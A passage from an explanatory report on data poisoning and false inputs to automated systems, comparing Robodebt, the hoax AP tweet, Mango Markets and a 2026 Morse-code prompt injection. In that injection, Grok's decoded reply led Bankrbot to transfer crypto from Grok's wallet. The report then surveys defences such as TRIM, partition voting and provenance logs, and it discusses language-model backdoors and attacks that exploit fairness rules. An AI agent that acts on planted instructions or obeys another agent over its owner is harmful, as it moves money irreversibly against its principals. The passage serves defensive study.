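| Alleged debt | $0 | $425 | $5,525 |

The $175 is 600 − ½ × (1,000 − 150). She owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of $5,525.

The average is $1,000 too low in each fortnight she worked and $1,000 too high in each fortnight she was unemployed, so her annual income is correct. But she claimed benefits only in the unemployed fortnights, so the errors in her benefit do not cancel out. Someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight would have been assessed correctly, so the false debts fell mainly on people with irregular earnings. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme wrote in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuitable for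 students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

The department could have prevented false calculations from costing anyone money by checking them with employers before asking for repayment. Instead, it made recipients disprove the debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how the department had calculated the debt and, during some periods, did not include a telephone number. The department told people to submit payslips and bank statements online, and the Commission heard evidence that it refused to review debts without them. Many people do not keep payslips from casual jobs for years, but the scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

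Suppose an agency sends 1,000 false demands for $2,000 each, and 40% of the recipients can find their payslips. If recipients have to disprove the debts, the other 600 people pay a total of $1.2 million that they do not owe. If the agency has to prove each debt from employers' records, those 600 people pay nothing, even though the agency started with the same corrupted figures.

The Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. On those figures, it collected over two-fifths of what it unlawfully demanded. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, gives a higher count of more than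 500,000 victims, which may include people who received a demand but did not pay.

Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averaging alone until November 2019, the month the Federal Court ruled against it. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. In 2020 the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement and, according to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports. The commissioner described income averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable" in a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report*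 (2023).

Although nobody poisoned the data, the scheme shows how a fixed calculation can apply one mistake to hundreds of thousands of people before their separate complaints stop it.

### The false tweet that sold shares

Attackers supplied the false input in two financial cases. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.93% in three minutes. This temporarily cut the companies' combined market value by $136.5 billion. According to SHINE's *Computers on autopilot trading rattle Dow Jones*, another index, the Dow Jones, lost 143 points in the two minutes after the tweet appeared at 1:08 p.m. and recovered fully by 1:18.

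In the Wall Street Journal article *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, Rogow (2013) attributes the start of the sell-off to a program that searched trusted news sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". This program closely resembles the one imagined earlier, which sells shares when it reads that a president has died. Two weeks later, regulators still had not identified the firm responsible. The speed of the fall makes automatic selling very likely, but nobody knows how much of the selling came from programs and how much from frightened people. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed the hack, though Press Herald noted that nobody had corroborated this.

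The $136.5 billion was a fall in prices, not money that investors lost for good. Someone who held shares throughout the ten minutes lost nothing. A fund that sold 10,000 shares at $99.07 and bought them back at $100 lost $9,300, and whoever traded with it gained the same amount. Some individual losses may have been large, but there is no published total. A bond trader quoted by International Business Times thought the hoax had done a lot of damage.

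Trading programs could have checked the tweet against the news wire that AP sends to other media. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the story never appeared there, so a program that waited for the wire would not have sold. According to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*, one company that supplied news to trading programs left Twitter out of its feed because so much of Twitter's content was useless.

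Waiting can cost a firm money, though, because other traders may act first on a true report. Suppose the delay costs the firm $20,000 each time a report is true and saves it $2 million each time a report is false. The firm should wait if more than about 1% of such reports are false. It may estimate that percentage from its own experience, but a hacker can plant a false report whenever the firm has most to lose.

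### A loan against an inflated price

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency exchange that ran on smart contracts, programs that carry out trades and loans without staff. In 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of the exchange's own token, MNGO, and of contracts linked to it. The program accepted his inflated holdings as collateral and let him withdraw about $110 million. AP could correct a false tweet by denying it, but the false input here was a price at which people had really traded. Prosecutors argued that "the more he pumped, the more he could steal," according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*.

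In a simplified example, a trader deposits 10 million tokens with a program that lends up to half of a deposit's market value. The tokens usually sell for 4 cents each, so the deposit is worth $400,000. The trader then spends $500,000 buying the token elsewhere until its price reaches 50 cents. The deposit now appears to be worth $5 million, so the program lends the trader $2.5 million. When the buying stops, the price falls back to 4 cents. The trader keeps the loan and abandons the deposit, gaining about $1.6 million and leaving the lenders with a loss of $2.1 million.

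The lending limit protected lenders if the price fell by up to half, which would cover most ordinary fluctuations, but not against someone who could choose how far to move the price and could borrow more with every increase. Manipulating the price this way was data poisoning in the broad sense, even though each trade was real.

Eisenberg's lawyers argued that his trades were a legal strategy that the exchange allowed. A New York jury convicted him, but in May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that the judge vacated the convictions for fraud and manipulation and acquitted Eisenberg of a third charge. TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* explains that Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and prosecutors had not shown a sufficient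 link to New York. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) adds that they had also failed to prove the false statement needed for wire fraud, the third charge.

That last point could matter for other automated lenders. A borrower who invents an income on a bank's form has made a false statement to the bank, but a manipulator has much less occasion to lie when a program lends based only on a price and has no form to fill in.

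The ruling does not make everything a program permits legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court did not apply the exchange's rules to Eisenberg's trades on other platforms, which it judged by their effect on the wider market. Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal, arguing that the judge "ignored critical evidence", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. The appeal appears to be undecided.

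### An AI agent that acted on a planted message

Few losses from AI agents acting on planted data have been well documented so far. The clearest recent example is small and involves xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. Another agent, Bankrbot, carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in posts. Its operator, Bankr, had automatically created a wallet for Grok's account.

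In May 2026 an attacker sent Grok a message in Morse code. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker had also given Grok's crypto wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer functions. Grok apparently decoded the message in a public reply, and Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner. Bankrbot then transferred 3 billion DRB tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 out of the wallet, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary.

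Bankr's founder said that about 80% of the money had come back and that the rest was in dispute. AMBCrypto put the share at 80% to 88% but had not seen official confirmation. If 80% is right, the lasting loss was perhaps $30,000 to $40,000. The recovery depended on public pressure, because nobody can recall a cryptocurrency transfer once the network has accepted it. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* contrasts this with a bad email sent by a customer-service agent, which somebody can still correct.

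The attacker did not need to poison either agent's training. The article treats the incident mainly as a failure of access controls, since Bankr's documentation describes safeguards such as a read-only mode. Irish Tech News' *The risks related to AI Agent Wallets* claims that someone had attacked the same wallet in the same way fourteen months earlier, and that the safeguard added in response was lost when an engineer rewrote the software. If so, human review would have been useful both when the engineer changed the code and when the agent moved the money.

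The same article links the incident to "related failures" that cost two other cryptocurrency projects, Kelp DAO and Drift Protocol, about $600 million combined. That description is too vague to establish that planted data misled an AI agent in either case.

### Speed, reversal and appeal

| Case | What the system relied on | Time until the harm | Could anyone undo it? | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
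| Lion Air 610 | One sensor | Minutes | No | Pilots, if they recognised the fault and used the switches |
| Qantas 72 | Three units, but an average of two | Under two seconds | The aircraft recovered, but people were hurt | Nobody until the command ended |
| Robodebt | One annual income per person | Weeks to years | Refunds came years later | Each recipient, with old payslips |
| AP tweet | Probably one post | Two to three minutes | Prices recovered, but completed trades generally stood | AP and the White House, by denying the story |
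| Mango Markets | A market price | Less than a day | Only if the borrower repaid | Nobody before the program released the money |
| Grok's wallet | One public reply | Almost immediate | Most of the money reportedly came back | Nobody before the transfer |

Speed alone is a poor guide to how much harm an automated system does. Share prices fell within minutes and recovered within ten, while Robodebt moved slowly and continued despite years of criticism. A public denial corrected the false belief across the whole market at once because it reached everyone who was trading. A successful Robodebt appeal cancelled one debt, but the same calculation was still used for the next person. An appeal protects other people only if someone who can change the rule hears about it.

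Aviation has a formal system for learning from single cases, and Airbus changed its software after one accident. But the system can also be slow. US regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash, more than four months after the Lion Air crash.

Having several sensors helped less than their number would suggest when the automated system was not comparing their readings. Qantas flight 72 had two correct readings available when its computers accepted a false one. Lion Air flight 610 had a second sensor that could have exposed the first sensor's error, but MCAS did not use it.

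Grok is a learned model, while MCAS, the Airbus computers, the Robodebt calculation and Mango's lending program all followed fixed rules. According to Rogow, the program that sold shares did too. A learned model that used only the Lion Air sensor could make the same mistake as MCAS, so the lesson about single sources applies directly to learned models. The lessons about appeals and irreversible actions also apply directly.

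A trained model is likely to be harder to repair than a fixed rule. Airbus could find and close the 1.2-second gap in its rules, but a neural network has no single line of code for an engineer to correct. A fixed rule also behaves normally again once its input is correct. Suppose the Australian government had used the Robodebt debts to train a fraud detector. The model would have learned from hundreds of thousands of false examples that people with irregular work tend to owe money. It could have kept flagging them after the department stopped averaging incomes, unless someone removed the examples and retrained it. If investigations of those people then produced more disputed debts for the next round of training, the error could grow, as it did in the automated bidding example.

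A learned system can also respond to inputs that its designers never considered. The trading program responded only to particular words in plain English, but Grok could apparently turn Morse code into an instruction. Designers cannot list every way to phrase or disguise a request, but they can limit what the system does in response. If Bankrbot had needed a person's approval for transfers above $1,000 a day, the attacker could have taken at most $1,000 on the first day, whatever the message contained.

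## Whether a system can be made robust to both bias and attack

A daily limit on transfers reduces the loss after a system has already accepted false data. Most technical defences act earlier, to keep false records from changing the estimate. Nearly all of them assume that honest records outnumber false ones and are right on average, so they work better against a small attack than against a systematic bias. Some defences keep a model's average error low, while others guarantee that the decision about a particular person stays the same.

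### The mean and the median

Suppose three sensors measure the same angle. Two correctly read 2.1 and 2.3 degrees, and the third gives a false reading. If the false reading is 50, the mean is 18.1 degrees, and if it is 500, the mean is 168.1. One bad sensor can therefore move the mean by any amount. The median, or middle value, is 2.3 in both cases, and a false reading that is far too low would only bring it down to 2.1. As long as fewer than half the readings are false, the median stays between the lowest and highest good readings.

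But the decision threshold may lie within that range. Suppose a health agency collects infection rates from 90 honest clinics. The rates follow a bell curve around 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. An attacker adds ten false clinics that each report 100%. The mean rises by 7 points to 37%, while the median rises by about 1.4 points. If the agency acts when the rate exceeds 35%, using the median prevents a wrong decision. If it acts above 31%, the attack causes a wrong decision with either method.

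The median does not help if every clinic uses a test that misses a fifth of infections, because the middle value is then also a fifth too low. The designers of the computers on Qantas flight 72 similarly worried that two sensors on the same side of the aircraft could be wrong in the same way.

Medians can also combine whole models. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model, each using its own records and sending in only the changes to the model's parameters. *SoK* (2025) compared ways of combining these changes when some participants had poisoned data. In one test on photographs in ten categories, plain averaging gave an accuracy of 55.8%, the median 59.2%, and an average that left out extreme values 61.7%. Another defence, Krum, keeps only the contribution most similar to the others. It scored 10.5%, about the same as guessing. Honest participants with unusual data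 can look like attackers, which may be why such a strict defence did so badly.

### Dropping the records that fit worst

Jagielski and colleagues, who attacked the warfarin models, also designed a defence for them called TRIM. The developer estimates how many records are false and subtracts that from the total to get *n*, the number to keep. TRIM then works as follows:

1. Choose *n* records at random and fit the model to them.
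2. Measure how far every record, including those left out, is from the model's prediction.
3. Keep the *n* records with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total error stops falling.

This usually took a few dozen rounds at most. The models' average squared error stayed within 1% of its level without poisoning, even though the attacks had been severe. Huber regression, which had lost little accuracy when 2% of the warfarin records were false, did much worse against these stronger attacks, and in one comparison its error was almost 1,300 times TRIM's.

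A small example shows what TRIM can miss. Four patients need weekly doses of 26, 30, 31 and 32 mg, and the "model" is their average, 29.75 mg. An attacker adds one false record, and the developer correctly assumes that one of the five records is false.

| False dose | Plain average | Record that TRIM drops | Average after TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 mg | 41.8 mg | The false 90 | 29.75 mg |
| 33 mg | 30.4 mg | The genuine 26 | 31.5 mg |

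TRIM removes the absurd record and restores the right answer. But it keeps the plausible false record and removes that of the genuine patient who needs only 26 mg, because the false dose is closer to the others. In that case TRIM leaves a larger error than the plain average does. Jagielski and colleagues argue that false records close to the genuine ones do little damage to the model, and the average here is indeed off by less than 2 mg. But the patient who needs an unusually low dose no longer influences the model, and a future patient like that may get too high a dose.

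The mathematical guarantee also leaves out some genuine records. Let *α* be the number of false records divided by the number of genuine ones. For the best solution to the problem that TRIM tries to solve, some group containing a share 1 − *α* of the genuine records satisfies:

average squared error ≤ (1 + *α*/(1 − *α*)) × the clean model's training loss

If a fifth of all records are false, *α* is 0.25. The model then fits at least 75% of the genuine records with an error no more than a third above the clean model's loss. The theorem does not limit the error on the other 25%, which could all belong to patients with the same rare gene. TRIM may also stop before it reaches the best solution.

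The developer has to guess how many records are false, and Müller and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on this guess. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are false. A developer who assumes there are none removes nothing, while one who assumes 100 discards at least 80 genuine records. Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM only against attacks meant to increase the overall error, so its success is weak evidence that it would stop a poisoner who wants to change one patient's dose.

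### Votes from separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a defence that protects individual decisions. It divides the training records into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A record's contents alone determine which part it goes to, so adding a record cannot move the others. An inserted record can therefore affect only one model and change only one vote.

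Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 to give a patient the drug. An attacker who inserts 19 records can change the vote to 51 to 49 at most, and the patient still gets the drug. A 20th could produce a tie. If the winning option has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the number of inserted records that cannot change the result is:

*r* = (*a* − *b* − *t*)/2, rounded down

Here *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. If a tie would go against the drug, *r* is 19.5, which rounds down to 19. Altering a record counts as two changes because the new version may belong to a different part, so the same vote guarantees safety against only nine altered records.

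The hospital doesn't need a clean copy of its data to use this guarantee. If its training set already contains up to 19 inserted records, removing them would not change the patient's treatment. The vote also shows which decisions are fragile, since a result of 51 to 49 may depend on one record.

Each model learns from only a small part of the data, which makes it less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, the set of photographs that Jagielski and Severi used. The table shows how many insertions or deletions in the training data would still leave at least half the test photographs correctly classified. The times are for training the models one after another on a single graphics processor.

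| Parts | Photographs per model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 | 75 minutes |
| 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 | 145 minutes |
| 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None | 5 hours |

With 1,000 parts, the vote got fewer than half the photographs right even without an attack. The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, because all the models can then learn general visual features from the full set of unlabelled photographs. With 1,000 parts, this version was 89.0% accurate, and its classifications of half the photographs withstood 392 changed labels.

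*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that no defence can improve on voting by more than a constant factor, if the conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data. That factor could still be large enough to matter to a hospital.

Levine and Feizi's guarantee assumes the worst case, in which a single false record changes a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 and an attacker has to change two votes to win. If each of those votes takes 30 changed labels to flip, the decision is safe against 59 changes, whereas Levine and Feizi's guarantee would cover only one.

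In their tests on CIFAR-10, the vote withstood a median of 219 changed labels with ten parts, compared with 173 with 1,000 parts. On handwritten digits, it withstood 356 with 12 parts and only 82 with 1,200. Levine and Feizi reported a higher number, 392, with a different type of model, but these results suggest that developers can get strong guarantees without training hundreds of models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found cases in which a single model trained on all the data had stronger guarantees than a vote. However, their method covers only changed labels, and it is exact only for neural networks of infinite width.

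A developer may care most about protecting one expensive decision. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied how many training labels an attacker would have to change to flip the decision on a chosen case. They proved that finding the exact number is NP-complete even for simple linear models, so no known method is fast on every large problem, but they could calculate lower and upper bounds. If the lower bound for a million-dollar loan is 400 labels and no outsider could change more than 50, the bank can rule out that kind of attack by an outsider on that loan.

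### Where voting fails

Voting can also stop backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. The guarantee is hard to achieve for large language models because even a unanimous vote of *k* models is safe against at most *k*/2 inserted records. Guaranteeing safety against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used would require at least 500 language models, each trained on one five-hundredth of the text.

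The real protection might be much better than this. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, so one document is very unlikely to poison a language model. If poisoning each of 100 models took 250 separate false documents, an attacker would need about 12,500 to overturn a unanimous vote. But nobody has proved such a guarantee for language models.

Systematic bias is a more basic problem. Suppose a dishonest supplier provides 2% of 100,000 records, all of them false, and the full set is divided among 100 models. Each model would train on about 20 false records. Most of the models may learn the same mistake and vote 95 to 5 for the wrong answer. The formula would then correctly certify that 44 or 45 inserted records could not change the decision, even though the decision is wrong and harms someone.

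Researchers are now applying the same ideas to other kinds of data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting to networks of linked records, such as accounts that send each other money. *PRA-RAG* (2026) protects systems that look up documents before they answer. In its standard test, the system finds eight texts, one of them false, draws several groups of three from them, and combines the groups in a way that limits the influence of outliers. Each group has a 62.5% chance of containing no false text. If two of the eight texts were false, that chance would fall to 36%.

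A vote on written answers can fail even when most of the answers are honest. Suppose eight honest answers all recommend refusing a payment but use different words, while two false answers approve it in identical words. A program that counts identical texts will approve the payment by two votes to one. *SMSR* (2026) measured this effect in AI agents with planted memories. In a run of 15 trials, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the program compared wording and 13.3% when it first reduced each answer to a verdict. In a larger test of 450 trials, the attack succeeded 37.8% of the time even when the program compared verdicts.

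### How fairness rules can help an attacker

A company may want its model to be about equally accurate for different groups. One common rule, equalized odds, compares the groups' error rates among people who had the same actual outcome. For example, among people who repaid their loans, the model should make mistakes about equally often for Black and white borrowers, and the same should hold among those who did not repay. The fairness gap is the larger of the two differences in error rates.

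In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found that this rule can make a model easier to poison. They used COMPAS, a data set often used to study predictions of whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The attacker added one record for every ten clean ones. In the experiment below, the attacker could choose which genuine records to add but could not change any. The table shows the gap on new cases, in percentage points, under the most damaging attack of this kind.

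| Gap allowed in training | Without an attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21 | 26 |
| 10 points | 11 | 29 |
| 1 point | 6 | 37 |
| 0 points | 7 | 53 |

Without an attack, the fairness rule cut the gap by about two-thirds. Under attack, the strictest rule produced the most unfair model. When the attacker added one record for every five clean ones, the models trained with the fairness rule were hardly more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome.

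Chang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the groups. The attack put most of its records in the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the rarer outcome. An ordinary model did not have to fit these records because they were few, and it misclassified almost all of them, whereas a fair model had to fit them.

Suppose the smallest subgroup has 200 records, and the model is wrong about 20 of them, or 10%. An attacker adds 100 records that the model also gets wrong, so the measured error rate becomes 120 out of 300, or 40%. The majority group has 5,000 records with the same outcome and an error rate of 10%. The fairness rule now requires the model either to learn from the misleading records or to do worse on the majority. If it only did worse on the majority, its error rate there would have to rise to 40%, so the 100 added records would cause 1,500 extra mistakes.

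The experiment probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because Chang and colleagues removed the hardest cases to predict from the clean data and the test data but let the attacker use them. Still, they found the same pattern in a second data set of census records.

Later theory confirms part of this result and disputes the rest. Konstantinov and Lampert showed in 2021 that several fairness rules can make a model very vulnerable when one group is small. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, then asked what happens if the model may make some decisions at random. Let *α* be the share of false data. The accuracy that the attacker can destroy depends on the rule:

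- With demographic parity, which requires equal shares of favourable decisions in every group, the loss is at most proportional to *α*. This is as good as having no fairness rule.
- With equal opportunity, which compares only people who merit a favourable decision, the loss can be proportional to √*α*. When 1% of the data is false, √*α* is 10%.
- With equalized odds, there are cases in which even a small *α* causes a large loss, and randomness does not help.

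The result for demographic parity follows from a simple bound. If a group makes up a share *r* of the population, the attacker can change its measured share of favourable decisions by at most:

*α* / ((1 − *α*)*r* + *α*)

With 1% of the data false, this is about 2 points for a group that makes up half the population and 17 points for one that makes up 5%. But restoring equality for the smaller group means changing the decisions about 17% of its members, who are less than 1% of the whole population. The model can do this by not using its estimate for a few randomly chosen members of the group. The total loss of accuracy is small, but a person who is denied a loan because of a random draw might reasonably call that unfair too.

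Removing the fairness rule does not solve the problem. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan (2025) made ordinary models discriminate against a protected group by adding a small share of carefully designed records, with little effect on overall accuracy. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a hard-to-notice backdoor attack that makes a model unfair. *Fairis* (2026) points out that when several organisations train a model together, an attacker can exploit the rule that combines their contributions fairly.

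Fairness can also conflict with other defences. TRIM drops the records that fit the model worst, and records of people from a small group with unusual circumstances often fit badly. A developer who uses TRIM alongside a fairness method should at least check how many genuine records TRIM removes from each group.

### Records of where data came from

Governments recommend protecting the data before anyone trains a model on it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued guidance with agencies from seven other countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and updated it in March 2026. The guidance says prevention often works better than detection and advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed log that people can add to but not delete from, so that organisations can see who changed a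 record and when.

Some of this advice would stop particular attacks. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. If the publisher of an image collection stores a hash for every picture, a developer can compare hashes and reject any picture that the new owner of an expired web address has replaced. Wikipedia could defend against last-minute edits by copying its pages in a random order or by holding back new edits until volunteers have reviewed them.

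A record can have a known origin and show no tampering, yet still be false. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a hash cannot reveal changes made before publication. The NSA notes that information about a file's origin does not show whether its content is true. An outdated target record, for example, would pass every hash check because nobody had changed it.

The NSA also suggests using a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This helps only if different people control those websites. It would stop an attacker with one site, but the Pravda network has more than 180.

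Two other pieces of the NSA's advice seem weaker. It recommends adding clean data so that a model "forgets" the poisoned samples. In experiments that Souly and colleagues published after this guidance, far more clean text did not stop the backdoor. The NSA also says that gradual changes in performance suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack. But its own examples of drift include a supplier switching from miles to kilometres, which would be a very abrupt change. Targeted poisoning may also cause no visible change at all.

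Both agencies recommend regular testing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that a comparison with reference data is invalid if that data is also poisoned. An organisation could keep a small test set that staff have checked by hand against original documents, and deny access to the people who supply its training data.

### Tests that count what an error costs

A stake-weighted test estimates the decision loss by adding up the harm that wrong answers would cause, whereas an ordinary test only counts them. Weighting by stakes also concentrates the checking on decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

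Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 have a stake of $1 million and the rest a stake of $10. It can afford to check 1,000. If it picks them at random, it will check only about ten of the expensive ones. Instead, it could check all 100 expensive decisions and a random 900 of the other 9,900, which is one in 11. To estimate the total loss, it divides the stake of each error by the chance that it would have checked that decision:

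estimated loss = the sum of *s*/*π* over all the errors it finds

*s* is the stake and *π* is the chance of checking. If the checks find five $1 million errors and three $10 errors, the estimate is 5 × $1 million + 3 × $10 × 11, or $5,000,330. About 0.4% of the decisions are wrong, but they put 5% of the money at risk. The $10 decisions still need some random checks, because an attacker who knows that nobody checks them could exploit them freely.

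The test works only if the organisation knows the stakes. If a false record makes a hospital look like a warehouse, a program that calculates stakes from that record will give the mistake a low priority. The stakes therefore have to come from another source. So do the correct answers, just as the database that screened medical answers was separate from the models' training text.

### One false record about one target

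Suppose a military database lists a school as a barracks. The label may be ten years old, or an intruder may have added it last week.

| Defence | What it would do | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three sources | Reject the label if the other two show a school | Sources that copy the same database |
| Dropping the worst-fitting records | Perhaps keep the label out of a model's training data, but leave it in the database | A label that looks plausible |
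| Certified voting | Limit the label's effect on training to one or two votes | Models that all look up the label when they vote |
| Signed log | Show who entered the label and when | An intruder with a valid password |
| Maximum age for records | Block an old label until someone checks it | A forged label with a recent date |
| Random checks of 18% of targets | Give an 18% chance that someone examines it | A reviewer who consults only the database |
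| Stake-weighted checks | Put it near the top of the list if a separate map shows children nearby | Stakes calculated from the false label |

TRIM and certified voting protect a model's training, so they cannot help a planner who looks up a single building and finds only the false record. The dropped-records test cannot help in that case either.

Comparing sources is more promising, but the rule for combining them matters. Suppose three sources each misidentify a building 5% of the time, independently. A majority will call a school a barracks about 0.7% of the time. If an intruder controls one source, this rises to nearly 10%, because a mistake by either of the other two is enough to form a majority. If the army strikes only when all three sources agree, the intruder succeeds only when both of the others are wrong, which happens 0.25% of the time.

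Under the stricter rule, the army would have to postpone about one in seven legitimate strikes while someone investigates, because even without an intruder, all three sources correctly identify a real barracks only 86% of the time. The rule would also make it easier for an attacker to protect a real barracks, since corrupting any one source would be enough to delay the strike. An advertiser would probably find the rule too expensive for a decision worth less than a cent, but the delay seems minor when an attack could kill a hundred children.
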